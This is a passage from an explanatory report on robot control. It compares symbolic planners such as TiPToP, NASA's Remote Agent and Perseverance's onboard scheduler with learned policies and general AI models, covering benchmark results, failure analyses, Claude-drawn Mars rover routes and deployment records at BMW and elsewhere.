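MolmoSpaces is a set of simulated household tasks from the Allen Institute for AI. Shen and colleagues ran TiPToP on all nine of its picking and placing tasks, for 1,000 episodes each. TiPToP succeeded in 46.1% of episodes, more than any policy that hadn't trained on data from the simulator. The best of those policies, a VLA called WALL-OSS-0.5, reached 41.3%, and π0.5-DROID reached 13.6%. MolmoBot, a VLA that had trained on such data, reached 60.1%. These leaderboard results date from about July 2026.

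TiPToP was strongest on complicated instructions. It beat even MolmoBot at placing one object next to another (38.0% against 28.7%). WALL-OSS-0.5 did better on the basic versions of picking and placing.

The simulator gave TiPToP exact distances, which a real robot has to estimate from images, and the average left out opening and closing tasks because TiPToP has no operators for them. Despite these advantages, it trailed MolmoBot by 14 points. If a company can simulate the robot's future work accurately, training a policy on that simulation may improve performance more than adding a planner. Otherwise, TiPToP has the advantage of needing no training data, and its developers adapted it to a different arm in two to three hours.

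### Where the planner's failures come from

In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced each of TiPToP's 55 failures to a part of the system:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The grasp missed or slipped | 31 |
| The estimated shape of an object was wrong | 13 |
| Gemini missed an object or marked it in the wrong place | 6 |
| The planner found no plan in time | 5 |

Errors in choosing the steps caused few failures here, and the choice of steps also explained little of the three-block gap at Tufts. If TiPToP could detect every bad grasp and retry it successfully, its success rate would rise from 68% to at most 86%. The developers plan to have it observe the scene again after each pick and placement.

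Because the modules are separate, the developers can also tell from the count that a better grasp network would help more than a better planner, and they can replace one without changing the other. By contrast, when π0.5-DROID reaches for the wrong toy, an observer can't tell whether the error came from interpreting the instruction or the image.

### General models that move the arm themselves

If understanding the instruction matters so much, a general vision-language model might do well without a separate planner or any robot training. Until recently, such models controlled robot arms very badly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which GPT-4 generated paths for a gripper but needed separate networks to locate the objects. In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues had several general models control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks from LIBERO (*Claude plays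 robotics*, 2026). The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of attempts.

GPT-6 Astra came out two months later and, according to Williams, briefly ranked first on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of π0.5. It performs much worse on tasks that require more precision. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a test in which Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

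Demonstrations help Astra on some tasks. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), it completed 40% of 25 trials on a real robot without a demonstration, and 80% after one demonstration of a similar task. It learned from that demonstration how to grasp a mango in a confined position. But in a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), ten demonstrations made little difference. Astra put a square part on a peg in 20% of attempts with or without them, and never finished a sorting task.

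Two studies compare smaller general models with a fine-tuned π0.5. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which issues commands such as "move forward by 12.20 mm". In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion parameters sees the gripper's axes drawn on the camera image and receives the distance to the nearest surface. Neither model had trained on robot movements, whereas π0.5 had trained on the tasks in both studies, with 50 demonstrations of each task in the second.

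| Test | General model | Fine-tuned π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, familiar simulated tasks | 66.7% | 98.3% |
| Same, reworded instructions | 58.3% | 98.3% |
| Same, changed objects | 46.7% | 95.0% |
| Same, changed positions | 51.7% | 36.7% |
| Same, changed task | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Yi and colleagues, six simple real tasks | 79.4% | 96.7% |
| Same, random positions, poses and colours | 77.3% | 40.2% |

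π0.5 is better when the test resembles its training, and the general models are better when the layout or the task changes. This is similar to TiPToP's pattern, though neither general model uses a symbolic planner. Part of a planner's advantage over VLAs may therefore belong to any system that works out the task afresh from what it sees.

MotorMind still has explicit structure. The model first writes a list of subgoals, each with a test for success, and other copies of the model check progress and revise the list. When Li and colleagues removed the planning role, success on the familiar tasks fell from 66.7% to zero; without replanning, it fell to 36.7%. The list does much of what a symbolic plan does, but it has no operators to guarantee that its steps are possible.

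The general models have two large weaknesses, imprecision and slowness. Yi and colleagues found that their model generally failed at harder jobs, such as folding a T-shirt or hanging a cup on a peg, until they trained it on demonstrations. MotorMind averaged 223 seconds per familiar task, compared with six for π0.5. Huxiu's *具身智能，变天了* (2026) reports that in an Nvidia test Astra, without any robot training, did better than π0.5 at picking and placing but needed 18.56 seconds for each decision.

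Combining a general model with a VLA reduces how much the general model has to reason. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compares Astra working alone with Astra handing part of the movement to π0.5. Over 50 simulated tasks, Astra used about 23 million tokens per task alone and 12 million with π0.5, and the combination succeeded in 48% of the tasks. But when Berman and colleagues had general models supervise a VLA, the pair did worse than the VLA alone. Pairs with earlier models lost most of the VLA's performance. Those with the best current models kept most of it, and the strongest models helped on tasks that the VLA couldn't do alone.

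### A general model against a classical system

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a direct comparison between a general model and a classical system by Toloka, which sells AI data sets. Toloka had the model, Astra, write a conventional control program that detects the objects, builds a 3D scene and plans a path for the arm. Astra then did the same job by steering the arm from camera images.

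On the harder of two tests, the robot had to pick a named object from three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Astra succeeded in 90% of 20 scenes when it controlled the robot directly, while the program it had written succeeded in 30%. On the easier test, with one object and one container, the program succeeded in only 60% of scenes. The program was good at finding the right object but failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, because nobody had anticipated them. Each attempt with direct control cost about $5.

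With 20 scenes, a gap of 60 points is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that general models beat planners. Toropov says such a program now takes one engineer a couple of evenings, and TiPToP took far more work on grasping and planning. Nobody has reported a test of TiPToP against Astra. The failures with clamps do resemble TiPToP's with bananas, which suggests that rigid assumptions about shape are a common weakness of this design.

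In a third arrangement in the same test, closer to the symbolic approach, Astra received only a text description of the scene and chose from a list of ready-made movements. It succeeded in 25% of scenes on the easier test. A fixed set of actions is useful only if the actions work and the description contains enough information to choose among them.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

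All of these experiments changed several things at once, so none isolates the effect of planning. A better experiment would pair each way of choosing steps with each set of skills. Duggan and colleagues tested π0 with and without a planner and the small diffusion policies with one, but they didn't test the small policies with a trained network choosing the order. Shen and colleagues suggest having TiPToP's planner call a VLA for individual skills. Comparing that system with the same VLA on its own would show what the planner adds.

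Such an experiment would also need to hold these things constant:

- Information: both systems should have the same camera images, distances, rules and signals that a step is complete.
- Feedback: TiPToP never looked again, and π0.5 did so continually. Both should be able to correct themselves.
- Effort: people who want each system to win should choose its settings, and the VLA should be a current one.
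- Tasks: outsiders should choose them, as in a fairer test of OntoAgent. They should include new orders of familiar steps, which favour planners, and cloth or cables, which favour learned policies.
- Limits: a system that takes four minutes and one that takes six seconds shouldn't count as equal because both finished.

TiPToP's real-world tests had only five trials per scene, while reliably distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes about 290 trials per robot. If researchers recorded the outcome of every step, they could also tell whether the robot chose the wrong step or chose the right one and carried it out badly.

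## The record in deployment

Robots in service meet conditions that no researcher chose, so their records can show faults that laboratory tests miss. The value of a record depends on how well failures were counted, and the robot's builders have usually done the counting. The best-documented symbolic systems have flown on spacecraft, where engineers routinely write up what went wrong. Companies that put learned robots to work have so far published more about the parts their robots handled than about failures.

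### The Remote Agent, 1999

In May 1999 NASA let a symbolic system called the Remote Agent run the spacecraft Deep Space 1. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three parts. A planner turned broad goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, into a schedule of tasks. It used a model of the spacecraft to add the steps a goal required, such as turning the spacecraft to point the camera at an asteroid before photographing it. An executive broke the tasks into commands and sent them. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with models of the components to work out what had failed and how to work around it.

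The team filed 580 problem reports in the two years before the flight, 233 of them about the planner. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that in most of the later planner reports, the planner was working correctly but ran out of time. The team had assumed in testing that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, when it could take over an hour. They had also compressed a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack that had made plans easy to find. They couldn't test every second at which the planner might have to replan, so they identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. They estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, and prepared a procedure for that case.

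The flight began on Monday 17 May. The Remote Agent planned, replanned after a simulated fault in a camera switch, took its pictures and started the engine. On Tuesday morning the controllers noticed that it hadn't ordered the engine to stop.

The plan was correct, but the executive had frozen. It ran several threads (sequences of instructions that a computer works through at the same time), and a programmer had left out a lock that should have kept two of them from interfering. When those two ran in an unlucky order, each waited for a signal from the other. This had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. If those runs had matched flight conditions, the 3/*N* rule would put the chance of a freeze at roughly one in a thousand or less. The timing on the spacecraft probably differed from the timing on the ground, though the team may just have been very unlucky.

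Formal verification would have helped here. Early in development, engineers had run a model checker on a related part of the software and found five timing errors that the developers agreed testing would have missed. They hadn't checked the part that froze, but a quick check after the flight found the error.

The team identified the cause by Tuesday afternoon. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the Remote Agent's own output supplied the clues. The team soon had a fix, but the mission's managers refused to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. They did accept a new six-hour scenario that the team had designed and tested overnight. During that run, a message about the engine was lost and the Remote Agent's record of the engine's state stopped matching the engine, though the mismatch happened to be harmless.

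Bernard and colleagues report that the Remote Agent experiment met 100% of its objectives. These were abilities to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure, so the agent could meet them all despite two unplanned faults. Sources differ on how long it ran. Energy Daily, reprinting JPL's release, reports 29 hours starting on the Monday and six hours on the Friday. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, list 48 hours, which was the planned length of the first run.

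### What Perseverance's planner decides

Reich and Chien also list a planner that ran on the satellite Earth Observing One for more than 12 years. An onboard planner has run the Perseverance rover's daily work on Mars since 5 October 2023. The rover is more complex than the satellite and operates in a less predictable place.

Earlier Mars rovers followed a fixed timetable from Earth. Operators couldn't predict how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they added a margin to every activity. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, reports that activities on the Curiosity rover took 28% less time than allocated on average. A rover that finishes early stays awake and uses power until the next activity is due.

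Perseverance's operators now send up to 100 activities, each with a priority, an expected duration, a window in which it may run and any conditions, such as "only after the drive has succeeded". The planner takes them in order of priority and schedules each one at a time that satisfies its constraints. Because it never moves an activity it has already placed, it can miss a schedule that a complete search would find, but it usually finishes within 30 seconds on a 133 MHz computer. A second program checks progress every second and starts activities earlier or later as needed. If the day departs far enough from the schedule, the planner makes a new one, about 16 times per sol (a Martian day).

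The planner also decides when the rover sleeps, wakes and warms up its motors. People choose the activities, including where to drive and which rock to drill, so the planner does less than STRIPS did on Shakey. Grounding is also much easier than in a store room, because the facts the planner needs are mostly temperatures, battery charge and whether an activity has finished. The planner's record is good evidence for explicit scheduling with well-measured inputs, but little evidence for or against symbolic systems that have to recognise objects.

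### Testing it and widening its authority

JPL's engineers started development in 2016 and the main test campaign in October 2021, after the rover had landed. By then they had real plans and temperatures from hundreds of sols to test with, so they dropped a planned set of randomised tests. Parjan and Gaines report that the team checked 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests, and found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several of the most serious anomalies concerned heating. The engineers also proved that the scheduling program always terminates by showing that every part of it does a bounded amount of work.

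In one test, activity C could start only if A had succeeded and B had finished. When an engineer made A fail, the planner dropped C but still ran D and E, each of which required only that the activity before it had finished or been dropped. The operators needed this behaviour so that one failure wouldn't cancel the rest of the day's activities.

The team then gave the planner control in steps, which Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes:

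1. Between May and July 2023 it ran the real rover three times. The first run lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleep, heating and radio contacts. The third was a full sol of real work.
2. In August 2023 the operations team rehearsed with a near-identical rover on Earth. More than 150 staff had taken a training course in July.
3. From October 2023 the planner could stretch, shorten and shift activities but had to keep them in order.
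4. Later it could also reorder them, start drives early and add optional activities when there was time and power to spare.

The engineers never switched on some abilities they had built, such as planning around the remaining data storage, because the benefit didn't justify the testing. At every stage, JPL enabled only the planner abilities it had tested. A developer can't divide a learned policy into separate abilities as neatly, but can restrict the tasks and places in which the policy runs.

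### Two years of results

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025. In that time it made 10,688 scheduling passes and ran 11,864 activities, and the rover drove 17.4 km. Operators never had to return to fixed timetables because of a fault, and did so only for a software update and for solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact.

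If each plan were an independent trial, 384 plans without a forced return would put the rate of forced returns below about 0.8%. That bound applies to the planner together with its operators, who simulate plans on the ground before sending them. Smaller problems were more common. From October 2023 to early 2025 the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, and Waldram links 25 of them to the new system, using a broad definition that included anything new in daily operations. Waldram attributes only 1.5 of the 25 to the planner's own flight software. One report, counted as half because the blame was shared, involved an activity that didn't get scheduled. In the other, the planner rejected a plan file that had arrived by an unusual route. Errors in the heating data that people prepared on the ground accounted for more of the reports. The team caught far more of the problems on the ground than on the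 rover.

Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that in its first year the planner saved about 10% of the electricity from the rover's generator by cutting idle time and unnecessary heating. About half of the saved energy was wasted because the battery was already nearly full, and this wasted energy was more than twice what the rover used for driving. The ground team estimated energy so cautiously that it rarely planned enough work to use the savings. Even so, earlier starts and later cut-offs added nearly 800 metres of driving.

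The planner helped most when something else failed. On sols 942 and 947, the rover's attempts to take a rock sample stopped partway through. Each time, the planner cancelled the heating and awake time scheduled for the steps that could no longer happen. This saved nearly 40% of a full battery, so the team could try again without a day of recharging. They finished the sample on the third attempt, and the same three-sol plan had room for a drive of more than 300 metres.

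On sol 1250 a joint in the arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than any model predicted. The planner waited, then ran the arm activity and the drive that followed. Under a fixed timetable the arm would have tried to move while still cold and the activity would have failed, as had happened eight times between sols 142 and 777.

These cases are the closest the record has to a controlled comparison, since the rover, the planet and most of the staff stayed the same. But they compare a planner with a fixed program, and they rely on JPL's own estimates of what would have happened otherwise, some of which Verma and colleagues concede are almost impossible to make accurately.

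The good record of the rover's driving software, which is separate from the planner, depended partly on people. The software builds a map of the terrain from stereo images and steers round obstacles. By September 2024 the rover had driven 75% of its distance in fully autonomous mode. On sol 1096 it reached ground where the software often couldn't find a safe path. It correctly stopped and reported this, so the failure wouldn't appear in a count of accidents. For the next two months people planned the drives from what they could see in the images, and drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 for autonomous ones.

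### Two drives drawn by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025 (sols 1,707 and 1,709), the Perseverance rover followed routes drawn by Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. NASA gives the distances as 210 and 246 metres. JPL's engineers gave Claude the orbital images and slope data that human planners use. Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a chain of waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

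NASA's account describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first supplied the model with data and experience from years of driving, and made minor changes when they reviewed its plans. In one narrow corridor, photographs from the ground, which the model didn't have, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers split the route into finer sections.

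That correction matters more for reliability than the distance driven, because the model planned from incomplete information and people with better information corrected its route. Neither account covers what would have happened to the rover on the original route, and the ripples may have been harmless. Two successes are also too few to estimate a failure rate with any confidence.

The arrangement resembles the combinations described earlier, in which a language model proposes and other software checks. Here the checks included a simulation, a review by experienced drivers and the rover's own obstacle avoidance between waypoints. The model ran on Earth, hours before the drive, so there was time for it to evaluate and revise its route. JPL's engineers estimate that this approach would halve route-planning time. The estimate covers only planning time, so it could be true even if the model's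 routes were slightly worse than a person's, as long as the review stays in place.

### A humanoid at BMW

The most complete public figures for a learned robot in a factory come from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the humanoid Figure 02 loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture in 2025. BMW Group reports that in ten months the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. As the customer, BMW has less reason than the robot's maker to overstate the results, although it also presents the project as proof of its own strategy.

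Figure set three targets for its robot, according to *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. The robot had to complete a cycle in 84 seconds, place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and need no human intervention during a shift. Figure does not say how often the robot met these targets. It says that hardware failures were minimal and that the forearm failed most often, but gives no number for either. BMW's account does not give the number of interventions or misplaced parts.

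Some of the missing information can be estimated. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, and 1,250 hours divided by 30,000 is 150 seconds per cycle. That is much longer than the 84-second target, but the hours may include waiting for the line, so the robot itself was not necessarily slow. Both companies mention ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would total more than 2,000 hours over ten months. The reported 1,250 hours is closer to six months of full shifts. At 99% accuracy, 30,000 cycles would include about 300 with a misplaced part. The published figures are also compatible with 30 or 3,000, a difference that matters a lot to a factory.

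The number of robots Figure has had working at BMW is uncertain. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a fleet was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a robot had only practised outside production hours until some time in March, and that a single robot was working in live production at the time of the statement. In November, Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) put the number at two.

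It is also unclear how much this deployment tests learned policies. BMW says that workers could quickly transfer motion sequences trained in the laboratory to the production line, which suggests learning, but neither company describes how the robot chose its movements. The robot also does nearly the same job thousands of times, picking up the same kinds of part and placing them on the same fixture to within 5 millimetres. This tests precision and endurance, but it does little to test how well the robot copes with variety, which is the main advantage of a learned policy.

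BMW concludes that humanoid robots can do such work safely. If nobody was hurt in 1,250 hours, the upper bound on the injury rate under the 3/*N* rule is still about one every 420 hours, far above the limit for performance level d. The robot may well be far safer than that, particularly if fences or scanners keep people away from it, but the hours alone aren't enough to show it.

The next job is harder. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, says that the newer Figure 03 will take unsorted parts from large containers at Spartanburg and arrange them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The number of wrong or missing parts per trolley would be a much better measure of reliability than the total number of parts moved. BMW is also testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon, in Leipzig, and scheduled its pilot phase there to start in summer 2026.

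### Warehouses and surgery

The figures from warehouses are much larger. Amazon's engineers reported in 2025 that a robot for packing goods into fabric shelves had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse. Amazon both built and operates the robot, so no outside customer counted its errors. The robot combines trained perception with motion planning, so it is not clearly an example of either a symbolic architecture or a learned policy.

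In a widely reported laboratory study from 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had a learned system called SRT-H clip and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It completed all eight without human help. This shows that a learned policy can complete a delicate 17-step surgical task, but it isn't evidence from clinical use. Eight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%, and organs outside the body don't bleed or move with breathing.

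### Why nobody can rank these records

| System | Job | Time in service | Published failures | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Running a spacecraft | About 35 hours | One freeze, one lost message | Its developers |
| Perseverance's planner | Scheduling a rover's day | 656 sols by September 2025 | 25 linked anomaly reports by early 2025, no forced return to the old method | JPL, which built it |
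| Routes drawn by Claude | Choosing waypoints | Two drives | Minor corrections before sending | JPL and Anthropic |
| Figure 02 | Loading parts for welding | About 1,250 hours | Forearm faults, no number given | BMW and the maker |

The last two columns are the main obstacle to comparing the robots. The Remote Agent has the highest failure rate in the table, with two faults in 35 hours, but it also has the most thorough public account of its failures. Figure 02 might have done better or far worse than the Remote Agent. Ranking the robots by published failures would favor the companies that publish least.

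The jobs also differ in the consequences of a failure and the time available to respond. When Perseverance can't continue, it can stop and wait a day for instructions. A robot that stops beside a production line may hold up the welding robots within a minute or two. The operators also chose where each system would work. BMW picked the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines. JPL avoided long autonomous drives in difficult terrain during much of the planner's first year. These choices were sensible, but they make both records better than they would be at randomly chosen sites.

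Human backup also hides failures. When an operator corrects a rover's plan before sending it from Earth, or a factory technician straightens a part on the fixture, the fault that would have followed never appears in the robot's record. Unless someone writes down each correction, the record shows only how the robot performs with human help, and nobody can tell how it would perform without it.

Failures of driverless cars are hard to count even when regulators require companies to report them. For years California made companies testing such cars report how often the software handed control back or the safety driver took over. The companies drove on different roads and had some freedom in deciding which takeovers to report, so a low number could mean better software, easier streets or safety drivers who were slower to intervene. Companies have less freedom in deciding what counts as a crash,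 and since 2021 US federal rules have required them to report crashes. But serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate requires a great deal of driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers in terms of deaths. This is the 3/*N* rule again, applied to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The results wouldn't settle the dispute over robot control, because driverless cars typically combine trained networks with maps, planners and hand-written rules, in a mixture that varies between companies.

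None of the four deployments in the table ran a symbolic and a learned controller on the same job. A factory could run that comparison at moderate cost. BMW's loading task has a fixed cycle and a clear definition of success, so a plant could alternate shifts between a learned policy and a conventional program with a planner, and have its own staff log every misplaced part and intervention. Distinguishing a 1% error rate from 0.5% would take about 4,700 cycles with each system. At the pace Figure 02 averaged in Spartanburg, that is roughly 20 ten-hour shifts each, or eight working weeks in all.
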